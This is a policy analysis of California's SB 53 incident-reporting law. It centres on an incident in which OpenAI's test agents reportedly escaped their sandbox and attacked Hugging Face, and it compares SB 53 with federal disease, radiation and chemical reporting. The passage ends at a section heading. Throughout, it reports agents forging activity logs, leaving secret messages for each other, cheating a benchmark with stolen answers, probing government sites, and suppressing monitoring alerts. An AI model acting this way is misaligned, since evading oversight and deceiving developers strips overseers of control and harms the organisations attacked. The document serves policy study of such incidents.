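Jonathan Snow, deputy director for Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told the hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident was unusual because the AI company was the source of the attack and its own models had escaped its control.

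Snow was probably right about three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena applied the statute's wording to the fourth, deception, in July, before the investigators published their findings.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, because the agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR has since partly answered that question. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a clearly deceptive technique.

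Forging the logs might have been deception of the developer, since OpenAI was relying on them, but breaking into Hugging Face was not.

It is less certain that the agents forged the logs to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and its lawyers could say that any effect on monitoring was incidental. This defence is weak if the false entries hid the escape, because hiding it was then part of the plan for getting the answers. It is much stronger if the entries only made a cheated test result look genuine, because the agents would then have deceived whoever scored the test without interfering with the monitoring.

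Commentators disagree about whether the law's exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. Their reading fits the text better, because the test, on a benchmark called ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. They know of nothing in the test that was meant to provoke an attack on a real company or the forging of logs.

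On increased catastrophic risk, Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes an agent's actions potentially more serious, but say the same is true of most improvements in AI models. Because the incident caused no injuries and limited financial harm, they see it as far from the mass casualties or vast damage that the statute describes.

There is also a reasonable argument that the intrusion demonstrated increased risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that conducts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, and these agents did both. California alleges that about 700 of them took roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI itself wrote that the incident implied that capabilities seen in testing "do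 apply in real-world settings", which suggests that the incident changed its view of what its models can do to real companies.

The weak point in this argument is that the manner of the deception has to demonstrate the increase. The deception here was forging logs, which shows that the agents can hide, but the evidence that they can hack comes from the break-in. A state official could reply that the two abilities should be considered together, because an agent that has both has more time to cause damage before anyone stops it.

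The event was probably still not reportable, but the question is closer than Snow's answer suggests. The investigators published their findings 16 days after he spoke, and Cal OES does not appear to have publicly revisited its position. No lawyer or official appears to have argued publicly that the event qualified.

### Which governments heard, and from whom

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to "law enforcement agencies". It did not name them or say when it made the report. The FBI is the most likely recipient, and it should then have told CISA. It is not publicly known whether the FBI received the report or told CISA.

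At that point the complaint concerned an unknown attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported on 21 July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive had just said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement may have made the FBI less likely to pursue the case.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported in the week of OpenAI's announcement. The spokesperson did not name any agency or give a date. OpenAI's own statement and updates describe contacts with Hugging Face, outside advisers, the maker of the flawed software that the agents had exploited, and the owners of other affected services, but do not mention a government.

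So several basic facts are missing from the public record:

- which federal agency heard first, and on what date
- whether OpenAI told the government before it told the public
- whether Cal OES or the Attorney General passed anything to a federal office.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, may have known about the intrusion early. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. He could have heard through a channel unrelated to SB 53, such as the binding agreement OpenAI signed when his office cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, which included security commitments.

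Other officials had to write to OpenAI for information. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), whose committee oversees CISA, sent the company questions at the end of July about how it secured and monitored its testing. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Politicians also write such letters for publicity, but these suggest that no official channel had given them the facts.

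*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that by the end of September the Federal Trade Commission was also looking into OpenAI and other developers. The commission enforces consumer-protection law, so it could penalise a company for misleading the public but would not help find an escaped agent.

#### US government websites

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. Because the federal government was itself a target, its agencies could have detected the probes without any report. But an agency might not treat a failed probe as an incident it must report to CISA, and an agency that noticed the traffic would have had trouble tracing it to OpenAI's test agents.

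It is unclear when OpenAI told the agencies that run the sites, or whether it told CISA or the FBI separately. In October, an OpenAI spokesperson said in general terms that the company had notified affected organisations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 probably did not require a report, since no one was hurt.

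#### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case should be a good measure of how long a government waits for notice. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, International Business Times UK reports. The case involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint also refers to attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

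But the dates needed to measure the delay, when OpenAI discovered the access and when it told Australia, do not appear to be public. If OpenAI found the Australian access in the review it began after the Hugging Face attack, at least 20 days passed between the access and its discovery. None of those days would have counted towards any state's reporting deadline.

The same thing happened at Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July. During that week, the police could have had a complaint about an unknown intruder while the logs that would have identified it were in OpenAI's systems.

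### When a report would have been due

Suppose the Hugging Face attack had qualified as a critical safety incident and the reporting period had begun on 20 July. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but their 72-hour deadline is a useful comparison, as is a 48-hour deadline, which none of the three states uses.

| Deadline | Report due | What the public already knew |
|---|---|---|
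| 48 hours | 22 July | That OpenAI's models were responsible, and how the attack worked in outline |
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 23 July | The same |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | Also the flawed software product, the other services affected and Hugging Face's 23-page report |

None of these reports could have helped to stop the attack, which had ended a week before the reporting period began. A report on 22 July would also have come a day after OpenAI's public statement. The public already had three of the four items that SB 53 requires: the rough date, a description and the fact that the models were in internal testing. The fourth, the company's reasons for thinking the event qualified, would not have helped anyone trace the agents. It might still have interested Cal OES a good deal, because OpenAI would have had to explain how its models had deceived it and why this increased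 catastrophic risk.

A report that had to list the affected systems would have been more useful to a responder on 22 or 23 July. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account as a relay and another to store data. OpenAI also named Artifactory, the software whose previously unknown flaw had let the models reach the internet. With those names five days earlier, the FBI could have asked the four services to preserve their records, and CISA could have checked whether other organisations using Artifactory were exposed. However, OpenAI was still investigating and may not have found the accounts by then.

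By 4 August, a minimal SB 53 report would have contained less information than the newspapers or Hugging Face's website. But six days before the hearing, it would have given Cal OES a formal document that it had clear power to send to the federal government.

The 4 August date is not certain either. If the event qualified only because of the forged logs, OpenAI could argue that it did not discover a critical safety incident until it found them. The date it found them is not public. If it had learned of them only when METR published on 26 August, its report would have been due on 10 September.

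California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If those signs were as clear as the state says, a rule requiring reports of harmless escapes could have led OpenAI to warn officials before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI would first have had to understand the signs, and it says it did not make the connection until 20 July.

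The comparison also depends on OpenAI's choice to publish. Without its statement, Hugging Face might still not know who attacked it, and a confidential report to California, even one 15 days late, could have been the only way for a government to find out. KQED pointed out in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to disclose it.

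### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The best-known allegation is that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state has not published a list, and it says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents the company knows of.

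California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with its subpoenas, supplying only public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations. The redacted communications might be notices that OpenAI sent to organisations its agents had affected, possibly including government agencies. If so, Bonta's office may hold a partial record of whom OpenAI told.

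The suit rests on two older areas of law:

- Unfair competition. This law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents access other organisations' systems without permission.
- Public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public at large, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

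Neither claim depends on OpenAI failing to file an incident report. SB 53 could still be relevant because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses OpenAI of not doing the monitoring required by its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. But the complaint's caption cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

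California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both entities, the penalties could reach $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted another way, such as by the number of people misled. The court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than either figure.

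OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He also said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own agents, which supports his point about other labs. OpenAI has published more about its failure than SB 53 would have required it to file. None of this answers the complaint that OpenAI withheld details of the other incidents.

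As of mid-November, the state still needed more information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office was asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

### Whether anyone has filed under SB 53

No developer appears to have a critical safety incident report under SB 53 on public record. This is only weak evidence that none has been filed, because the reports are confidential. Even after Snow's answer at the hearing, it is unclear whether OpenAI filed one, because it could have voluntarily told Cal OES about an event that it was not required to report.

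Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for reporting an incident. Both remarks are consistent with the portal having received no reports. If developers have filed nothing, that may be because no incident qualified or because they decided too readily that none did.

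One of OpenAI's later disclosures may be a better candidate for a report than the Hugging Face attack. In early October, according to the Associated Press, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, and it would be easy to show that the agent had subverted OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI would still have decided for itself whether suppressing an alert counts as deception and whether it demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. If the company decided against filing, it did not have to tell Cal OES why.

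## How disease, radiation and chemical-spill reports reach federal agencies

California's channel has no public track record, but some older reporting systems do. States report infectious diseases to the federal government voluntarily, while states that license users of radioactive materials must report serious events to it. A company that spills a hazardous chemical must itself call federal, state and local bodies.

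### Infectious diseases: voluntary hand-over

State and local laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases. The reports usually go to a local health department and then to the state, which can notify the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). No federal law requires the state to do so, and CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* describes this notification as voluntary.

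Every state, five territories, New York City and the District of Columbia voluntarily send disease case reports to CDC, according to the agency. CDC receives nearly 3 million of these reports each year, according to *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, a page by the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which represents the officials who do this work.

The voluntary system probably works partly because states and CDC agree in advance on what to send. The council and CDC review the list of about 120 conditions every year, and CDC maintains standard case definitions so that states count cases the same way. Gaps remain because each state decides which diseases its doctors must report. Some states don't require reports of coccidioidomycosis, a fungal infection also called valley fever, and send CDC none.

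The system has been much weaker on speed. In *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, Jajosky and Groseclose (2004), both then at CDC, measured reporting delays for seven diseases between 1999 and 2001. The median delay from the day a patient fell ill ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for whooping cough. Delays also varied widely by state. For meningococcal cases dated from the laboratory result, the median was two days in one state and 117 in another.

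Much of this delay comes before the hand-over, while a patient sees a doctor and waits for a test. The study's closest measure of the hand-over is the delay after someone first reported the case to the local health system, which had a median of 9 to 26 days, depending on the disease. Those figures come from few cases (71 for meningococcal disease, from seven states) and include time reports spent at local health departments. They are also estimates, because CDC's data did not show when a report arrived.

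States sent their data weekly, and some waited for cases to be confirmed even though CDC recommended reporting suspected ones as soon as the state heard of them. Cal OES could easily hold an AI incident report in the same way until it had established what happened.

Jajosky and Groseclose concluded that the data arrived soon enough for following trends and deciding where to spend money. For every disease except hepatitis A, which has an incubation period of about a month, the data arrived too late to help much in stopping an outbreak across several states. Only 4% of salmonella cases reached the national system within one incubation period of the patient falling ill. The figures are 25 years old, and electronic reporting has probably shortened the delays. They also leave out phone calls, which state officials could make at any time.

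A legal deadline may help reports arrive on time. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* found that Dutch doctors and laboratories made 51% of notifications on time in 2008, the last year of an older law, and 82% in 2016–2017. It also counted 14,044 of 14,810 cases as reaching the national health institute within the legal limit, which is about 95%, though the paper gives 98.4%. Other things may have improved over those years, and timely reporting is easier in a small country with one national law than across 50 states.

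### Radioactive materials: mandatory hand-over

Hospitals, factories and laboratories need a licence to use radioactive materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue it, but since 1959 federal law has also let the NRC hand licensing over to a state by agreement with its governor. About 40 "Agreement States" now oversee roughly 16,000 of the country's 18,000 licensed users. The NRC can still suspend an agreement, and a state's programme must stay compatible with the NRC's.

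Before 1997, compatibility did not require states to pass on accident reports, and reporting was poor. *Nuclear Regulation* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined five years of "abnormal occurrences", the serious events that the NRC must report to Congress. Only 22 of the 91 came from Agreement States, which regulated twice as many licensees as the NRC. If serious events were equally common among state and NRC licensees, the states should have supplied about 60. GAO also found at least four occurrences missing from the reports to Congress, including radiation-related deaths.

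GAO recommended that the NRC require states to report, and the NRC did so on 30 June 1997. NRC's *Handbook on Nuclear Material Event Reporting for the Agreement States* (2024) and the agency's 2025 filing, NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for "Nuclear Material Events Database (NMED)"*, set out how a report now travels:

1. The licensee reports the event to the state, under state rules compatible with the NRC's.
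2. If the event poses a significant hazard, the state phones the NRC's operations centre within 24 hours of hearing about it. Where the licensee has to report "immediately", the NRC accepts the state's call within four hours, according to NRC's *Availability of Revisions to Procedure SA-300* (2024).
3. The state sends a written report within 30 days of the call, covering what it did and what any investigation found.
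4. The event goes into the Nuclear Material Events Database, which the NRC and the states share. Its record stays open until the state says it has nothing more to add.

The database has standard fields for the licensee's name and address, the dates, the cause, the corrective action and whether anyone has told the FBI or other states. Under NRC rules for events that involve more than one state, the state where the event happened reports it. If a radioactive source goes missing and no one knows where, its last confirmed location counts as the place where the event happened. The three AI laws don't settle which state should take the lead on an escaped agent.

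California's SB 53 requires officials to weigh the risks of sharing sensitive information before they send a report. A state radiation official, however, can phone the NRC's operations centre without first checking for sensitive information, because the NRC does that check itself. The state has to remove sensitive details only from what it later submits to the database.

#### What federal reviews found

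The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Agreement State Program* (2009) found that some states may have underreported events to the database, despite their duty to report. One state had submitted far fewer than its programme's size would suggest. NRC teams review each state roughly every four years, but their instructions did not tell them to check whether the state should have reported events it had left out. The audit recommended adding that check.

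The evidence was indirect, since the auditors compared totals and did not identify particular events that a state had hidden. NRC staff welcomed the recommendations but rejected any suggestion that the programme was failing. Even so, the audit exposed a weakness that any mandatory hand-over would share, because a federal agency can easily check the reports it receives but has to search for any that were never sent.

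Federal warnings did not always reach the states either. In February 2008 an unidentified buyer made a suspicious inquiry to a company licensed to handle radioactive material. An NRC regional office asked the agency's five state liaison officers to have their states alert other suppliers. Two of the five knew nothing about the inquiry when the auditors asked, and the NRC had not contacted at least two states. Some state officials also complained that the NRC sent so many emails that they struggled to pick out the important ones.

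Passing reports from states to the NRC takes some time and money, though not very much. In 2000 the NRC set up a working group after states and its own regional offices complained that event reports were taking significant resources from their programmes. The 2025 filing estimates that all the states together spend 720 hours a year on about 450 reports, not counting the work of getting the information from licensees. The NRC spends about $1 million a year on its side. Because of tight budgets, the NRC stopped adding events below the reporting threshold to the database in April 2019, so it no longer keeps a shared record of the minor events that states once reported voluntarily.

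### Chemical releases: parallel notification

Reports of chemical releases go directly to the federal government, without a state having to pass them on. Under a federal law, CERCLA, the person in charge of a site must immediately call the National Response Center, a federal hotline, if the site releases more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance within 24 hours. A second law, EPCRA, requires the company to notify state and local emergency bodies in any area the release is likely to affect, as EPA (2022) explains. Local responders can start an evacuation while federal officials decide whether to send help, without either waiting for the other to share a report.

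The quantity released triggers these duties, even if nobody is hurt. Under *42 USC 11004*, releases that expose only people on the site are exempt from the state and local notice.

The first notice can be incomplete, because the U.S. Code requires the company to include only what it knows and can provide without delaying the response. The company then sends a detailed written report to the state and local bodies as soon as practicable, and they must make it public. This two-step approach addresses much of the AI industry's complaint that strict deadlines take people away from an emergency, because the first step is a phone call.

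A carrier of hazardous cargo must notify the National Response Center within 12 hours of a reportable incident. The notice must give a phone number and say whether there is still a danger to life at the scene. These are close to the two items that would help most in an SB 53 report, but SB 53 requires neither. If the cargo is radioactive, the National Response Center passes the report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and to state emergency centres. A state that hears first should tell the company to call the National Response Center, or make the call itself.

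Parallel notification fails if the company doesn't call, because neither level of government then hears from it. The deadline is also vague, since the EPA says that neither the law nor its regulations define "immediate." The statutes are not evidence of how promptly companies report, so the case for this design rests more on logic than the case against voluntary hand-over, which is supported by GAO's figures and the disease delays.

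### Which design SB 53 resembles

SB 53 is closest to the disease system, because the state may pass a report on but doesn't have to. New York and Illinois chose the same design. California's 24-hour rule looks a little like parallel notification, but the developer has to tell only one authority.

| | Diseases | Radioactive materials | Chemical releases | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Voluntary hand-over | Mandatory hand-over | Parallel notification | Voluntary hand-over |
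| Who tells the federal government | State health department | State radiation regulator | The company | Cal OES or the Attorney General |
| Federal recipient | CDC | NRC operations centre | National Response Center | Not named |
| Deadline for telling it | None in federal law | 4 or 24 hours for serious events | Immediately | None |
| Common format | Agreed case definitions | Standard database fields | Set contents for the notice | Four items, with no federal format |
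| What the public can see | National statistics | Serious events, after five business days | Written follow-up reports | Anonymised annual summary |

The disease system shows that every state can come to share reports with federal agencies voluntarily. It was still slow, even with an agreed list, agreed definitions and one obvious recipient. SB 53 also makes sharing voluntary, but it has none of those three features.

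In Version B, the hospital case, when a federal agency gets the report depends heavily on the reporting rule. On the slow timetable, the developer learns about the patient on day 24 and reports to Cal OES on day 39. Under California's present rule, a federal agency might hear that afternoon or never. A 24-hour mandatory hand-over, like the one for radiation, would get the report to a federal office by day 40, and a parallel duty to call immediately would do so on about day 24.

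Most of the delay the law allows therefore comes from California's own 15-day deadline, which a rule about state officials can't shorten. A mandatory hand-over would ensure that federal responders received the report, but a parallel call would reach them sooner. If the law also made the escape itself reportable, as the chemical laws do for a release, the call could come on the Thursday of the first week, when engineers confirmed that the agent had escaped.

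### How far the comparison holds

All three older systems have a federal agency whose job is to receive the report. A radiation official who is unsure what to do can ask a named NRC liaison officer, and the NRC coordinates the federal response if the event becomes serious. No federal office clearly has the job of receiving reports of an escaped AI agent.

The NRC could also make reporting compulsory because it can take back the licensing authority it transferred to a state if that state refuses to report. There has never been a federal licensing system for frontier AI to transfer to California, so no federal agency has the same leverage over Cal OES.

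Definitions are harder to compare. A laboratory can confirm salmonella and a company can estimate how many pounds of a chemical it spilled, but no instrument can measure whether a model used "deceptive techniques". An agent running on outside servers is a fairly definite event, though, like a missing radioactive source. The NRC's rules require a licensee to report a missing source above a set quantity whether or not it has hurt anyone. The harmless escape in version A would be reportable by that standard.

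The number of events is probably the most important difference. Disease reports arrive in the millions, while the number filed under SB 53 could be zero. But serious radiation events are also rare, and the NRC expects about 30 a year, less than one for each Agreement State. It also expects about ten routine reports a year from the average state, which give officials practice with the form and the phone number before an emergency. Because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, Cal OES gets few routine reports, or none. California's allegations about OpenAI's testing suggest that routine events do happen, but the law doesn't require reports of most of them.

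Rare and confidential AI reports would also be very hard to audit. The inspector general could spot a state with suspiciously few radiation events because 35 Agreement States were reporting to the same database. With three states receiving AI reports, and perhaps one or two reports a year among them, a federal auditor could learn almost nothing from a total of zero.

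## Proposed changes and federal replacement of state reporting

The Hugging Face intrusion and the disclosures that followed it led to two sets of proposals. California officials, outside researchers and OpenAI suggested ways to strengthen the state system, while members of Congress worked on a federal one that could replace it. A proposal would help federal responders if it fixed any of four problems: the law doesn't cover an incident, a report comes late, a report has too little detail to act on, or Cal OES never passes a report on.

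### California's November recommendations

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to state law within two months. Among other things, he asked them how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the summer's hackings, according to CalMatters. The agency published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in mid-November, with advice from Cal OES and four outside experts.

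According to CalMatters and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the agency recommended that California:

- widen the range of safety incidents that companies must report
- require reports of critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days
- extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees
- license independent auditors, who would give state regulators their findings without redactions
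- let state officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

None of this has legal force without legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the announcement from Newsom's office, does not list a duty to notify federal agencies among its recommendations. CalMatters describes wider reporting "to government agencies" but doesn't identify the agencies. Newsom has promoted the package as California's answer to federal inaction, and a new duty to report to the federal government would fit poorly with that message.

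### Escapes that hurt nobody

In version A of the earlier example, an agent runs on rented servers for three days and nobody is hurt, so the developer probably doesn't have to report it to California. It would have to if legislators made loss of control reportable without an injury, though much would depend on their wording. SB 53 does not define loss of control, and a developer could argue that an agent it found and shut down within three days was never really out of control.

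Arnold and Llerena would rely less on that phrase. They think loss of control or deception should be enough to trigger a report but should not be required. Their test is whether the information is likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks, for example because it reveals advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a security failure. Version A would pass that test whatever anyone called it. Because the test is vaguer than the present one, they want an agency to have narrow power to refine it by regulation. The agency could then drop types of event that officials already understand well, which would not be possible with a fixed statutory list.

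In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, which addresses an earlier stage. The requirement would reduce the advantage a company now gains by monitoring poorly and so having less to report. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which may be part of its appeal to OpenAI.

The licensed auditors and the protected contractors could also help, because both might know about an escape that the developer had decided not to report. But auditors may be reluctant to upset a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The agency suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

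### Late reports

On the slow timetable for version B, engineers confirm the escape on day 3, the developer learns about the injured patient on day 24, and its report is due by day 39. If the proposed 48-hour deadline ran from discovery, as the current 15-day deadline does, the shorter deadline alone would move the due date to day 26. Making the escape itself reportable while keeping the 15-day deadline would move it to day 18. With both changes, the report would be due by day 5, when the hospital would still be looking for the cause of its failure.

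Widening the trigger therefore saves more time than shortening the deadline, although a shorter deadline is easier to explain and probably easier to pass.

Arnold and Llerena are less concerned about speed. They think a few severe incidents need a rapid response, but that many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have later deadlines so that engineers can fix the problem first. The breach is a doubtful example, since investigators would have wanted to know within days which four other services were involved. But Arnold and Llerena also propose a better rule for such cases, under which the company sends a simple notice at once and a full report when the event is over or when officials ask for it.

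### Thin reports and reports that stay with the state

A 48-hour deadline could make reports less detailed, because a company knows less after two days than after 15 days. Neither the Governor's announcement nor CalMatters mentions any addition to the four items SB 53 requires.

Arnold and Llerena would let the agency set the contents by regulation, and would give it investigative powers because officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event. They list questions that the public record on Hugging Face had left open in July. Some would mainly help policymakers, such as how strong the test environment was and what incentives the agents had. Others are what a responder would ask in the first phone call:

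- Is any of the harm still going on?
- How hard was it to regain control?
- How soon did the company alert the people affected, and the police?
- What remains uncertain about what the model can do?

If Cal OES received more reports with more detail, it would have to decide which to handle first. Ziosi and colleagues call triage of incident information one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, and they want the state to ensure it receives sufficient information on serious incidents. Both points are sensible, but good triage depends on what the reports contain. Officials can't prioritize an ongoing escape if the form has no field for whether the escape is ongoing. Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, has since joined Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has worked on these questions, but it would need several more to cover nights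 and weekends.

Arnold and Llerena go furthest on the hand-over to federal agencies among the people proposing changes to the state laws. They would have governments share reports with federal officials and also warn companies that have the same vulnerability. In version B, that would mean telling other hospitals about the weakness the agent used. But they propose no deadline for the hand-over, and if California adopted all their advice, an official at Cal OES might still not know whom to call.

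### Shutdown orders

The proposed shutdown power would apply when officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order when the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

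The power to order a shutdown would give Cal OES a reason to read reports quickly, and the investigation that follows an order would be the first the office clearly had to carry out. But an incident alone would not trigger that investigation. In version A, the developer ends the escape itself on the third day, so the state would have nothing to shut down and no duty to investigate.

An order would also do little about copies of an agent on servers the developer doesn't control. California could direct the developer to stop running the model, but someone would still have to find the other copies and get the hosting companies to remove them. If those companies were in other states, the FBI would be better placed to do this, but it would first need to know about the escape.

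### Objections to stronger reporting

Business groups that doubted 15 days was long enough will presumably object more to a 48-hour deadline, though a short notice followed by a full report would address most of their complaint.

The number of reports is harder to predict. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, so a wider trigger could have produced over 80 reports from one company. That would be a lot for an office that may have received none, but states handle roughly 450 reports of radioactive-materials events each year in about 720 staff hours. At that rate, 80 reports would take about 130 hours. AI reports would probably take longer because no one has much practice judging them, but it looks like a small team could handle them.

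Over-reporting would do the most harm if responders had to get through reports of dozens of finished escapes before reaching one still under way. This is another reason for the form to ask whether the incident is over.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to wider reporting than to the present law. A report about an injury usually describes something that has already gone wrong in public, while a report about a harmless escape may reveal a weakness in the company's defences that outsiders don't know about and engineers haven't finished fixing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. This would work for officials who want to learn from incidents over time, but not for the FBI, which would need to know whose agent had escaped.

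### Using a federal standard in place of California's

SB 53 already contains a way for federal reporting to take over from the state's, in subdivisions (h) to (j) of the section on incident reports, which CounselStack reproduces. They work in this order:

1. Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.
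2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with its reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer fails to meet it, the failure is a violation of California law.
4. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

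In version B, the developer would report to a federal office, and Cal OES, the state's emergency office, would have only a declaration, perhaps a year old, that the developer intended to do so. Even if the hospital were in Sacramento, Cal OES might hear about the agent from the hospital or the news. It would receive the report only if a federal agency chose to pass it down, which a California statute can't require.

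This would help federal responders, who would get reports without waiting for Cal OES to send them. The state would lose those reports, and Cal OES's annual report would no longer include the incidents they describe. The Attorney General could still sue a large developer for failing to meet the federal standard, but might not be able to see whether it had filed a report.

California would probably keep receiving the internal-use summaries, because the duty to send them is in a different section of the act. Cal OES could also wait to designate a federal standard until the federal agency agreed to share reports with the state. The statute allows Cal OES to designate a standard under which the state gets no copy, but doesn't require it to.

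Federal guidance is usually voluntary, but a developer that declared it would follow a designated guidance document could break California law by departing from it. If a federal agency repealed a designated rule, a developer that had relied on it could also argue, until Cal OES revoked the designation, that it was still in compliance because the federal standard no longer required anything.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal standard. In December 2026 it has little to choose from, since CIRCIA's unfinished rule deals only with cyber incidents and the October guidance on escaped agents requires no reports.

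### The executive order against state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to displace state AI laws without offering a reporting system in their place. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

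An executive order can't repeal a state statute. To remove SB 53, the administration would need either a court ruling or an act of Congress that preempts (overrides) it. The main legal fight so far has been over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI challenged. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court had ruled, so the suits set no precedent about what a state may require. Broadband Breakfast's account mentions no suit against SB 53.

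In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a different theory, asking for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory is right, it would be hard to apply to incident reports, because there is no federal reporting rule for SB 53 to conflict with.

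In March the White House asked Congress to adopt a framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). SB 53 would be an obvious target. States could still enforce general laws against AI developers, probably including the unfair-competition and nuisance laws in California's case against OpenAI.

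### The FRONTIER Act

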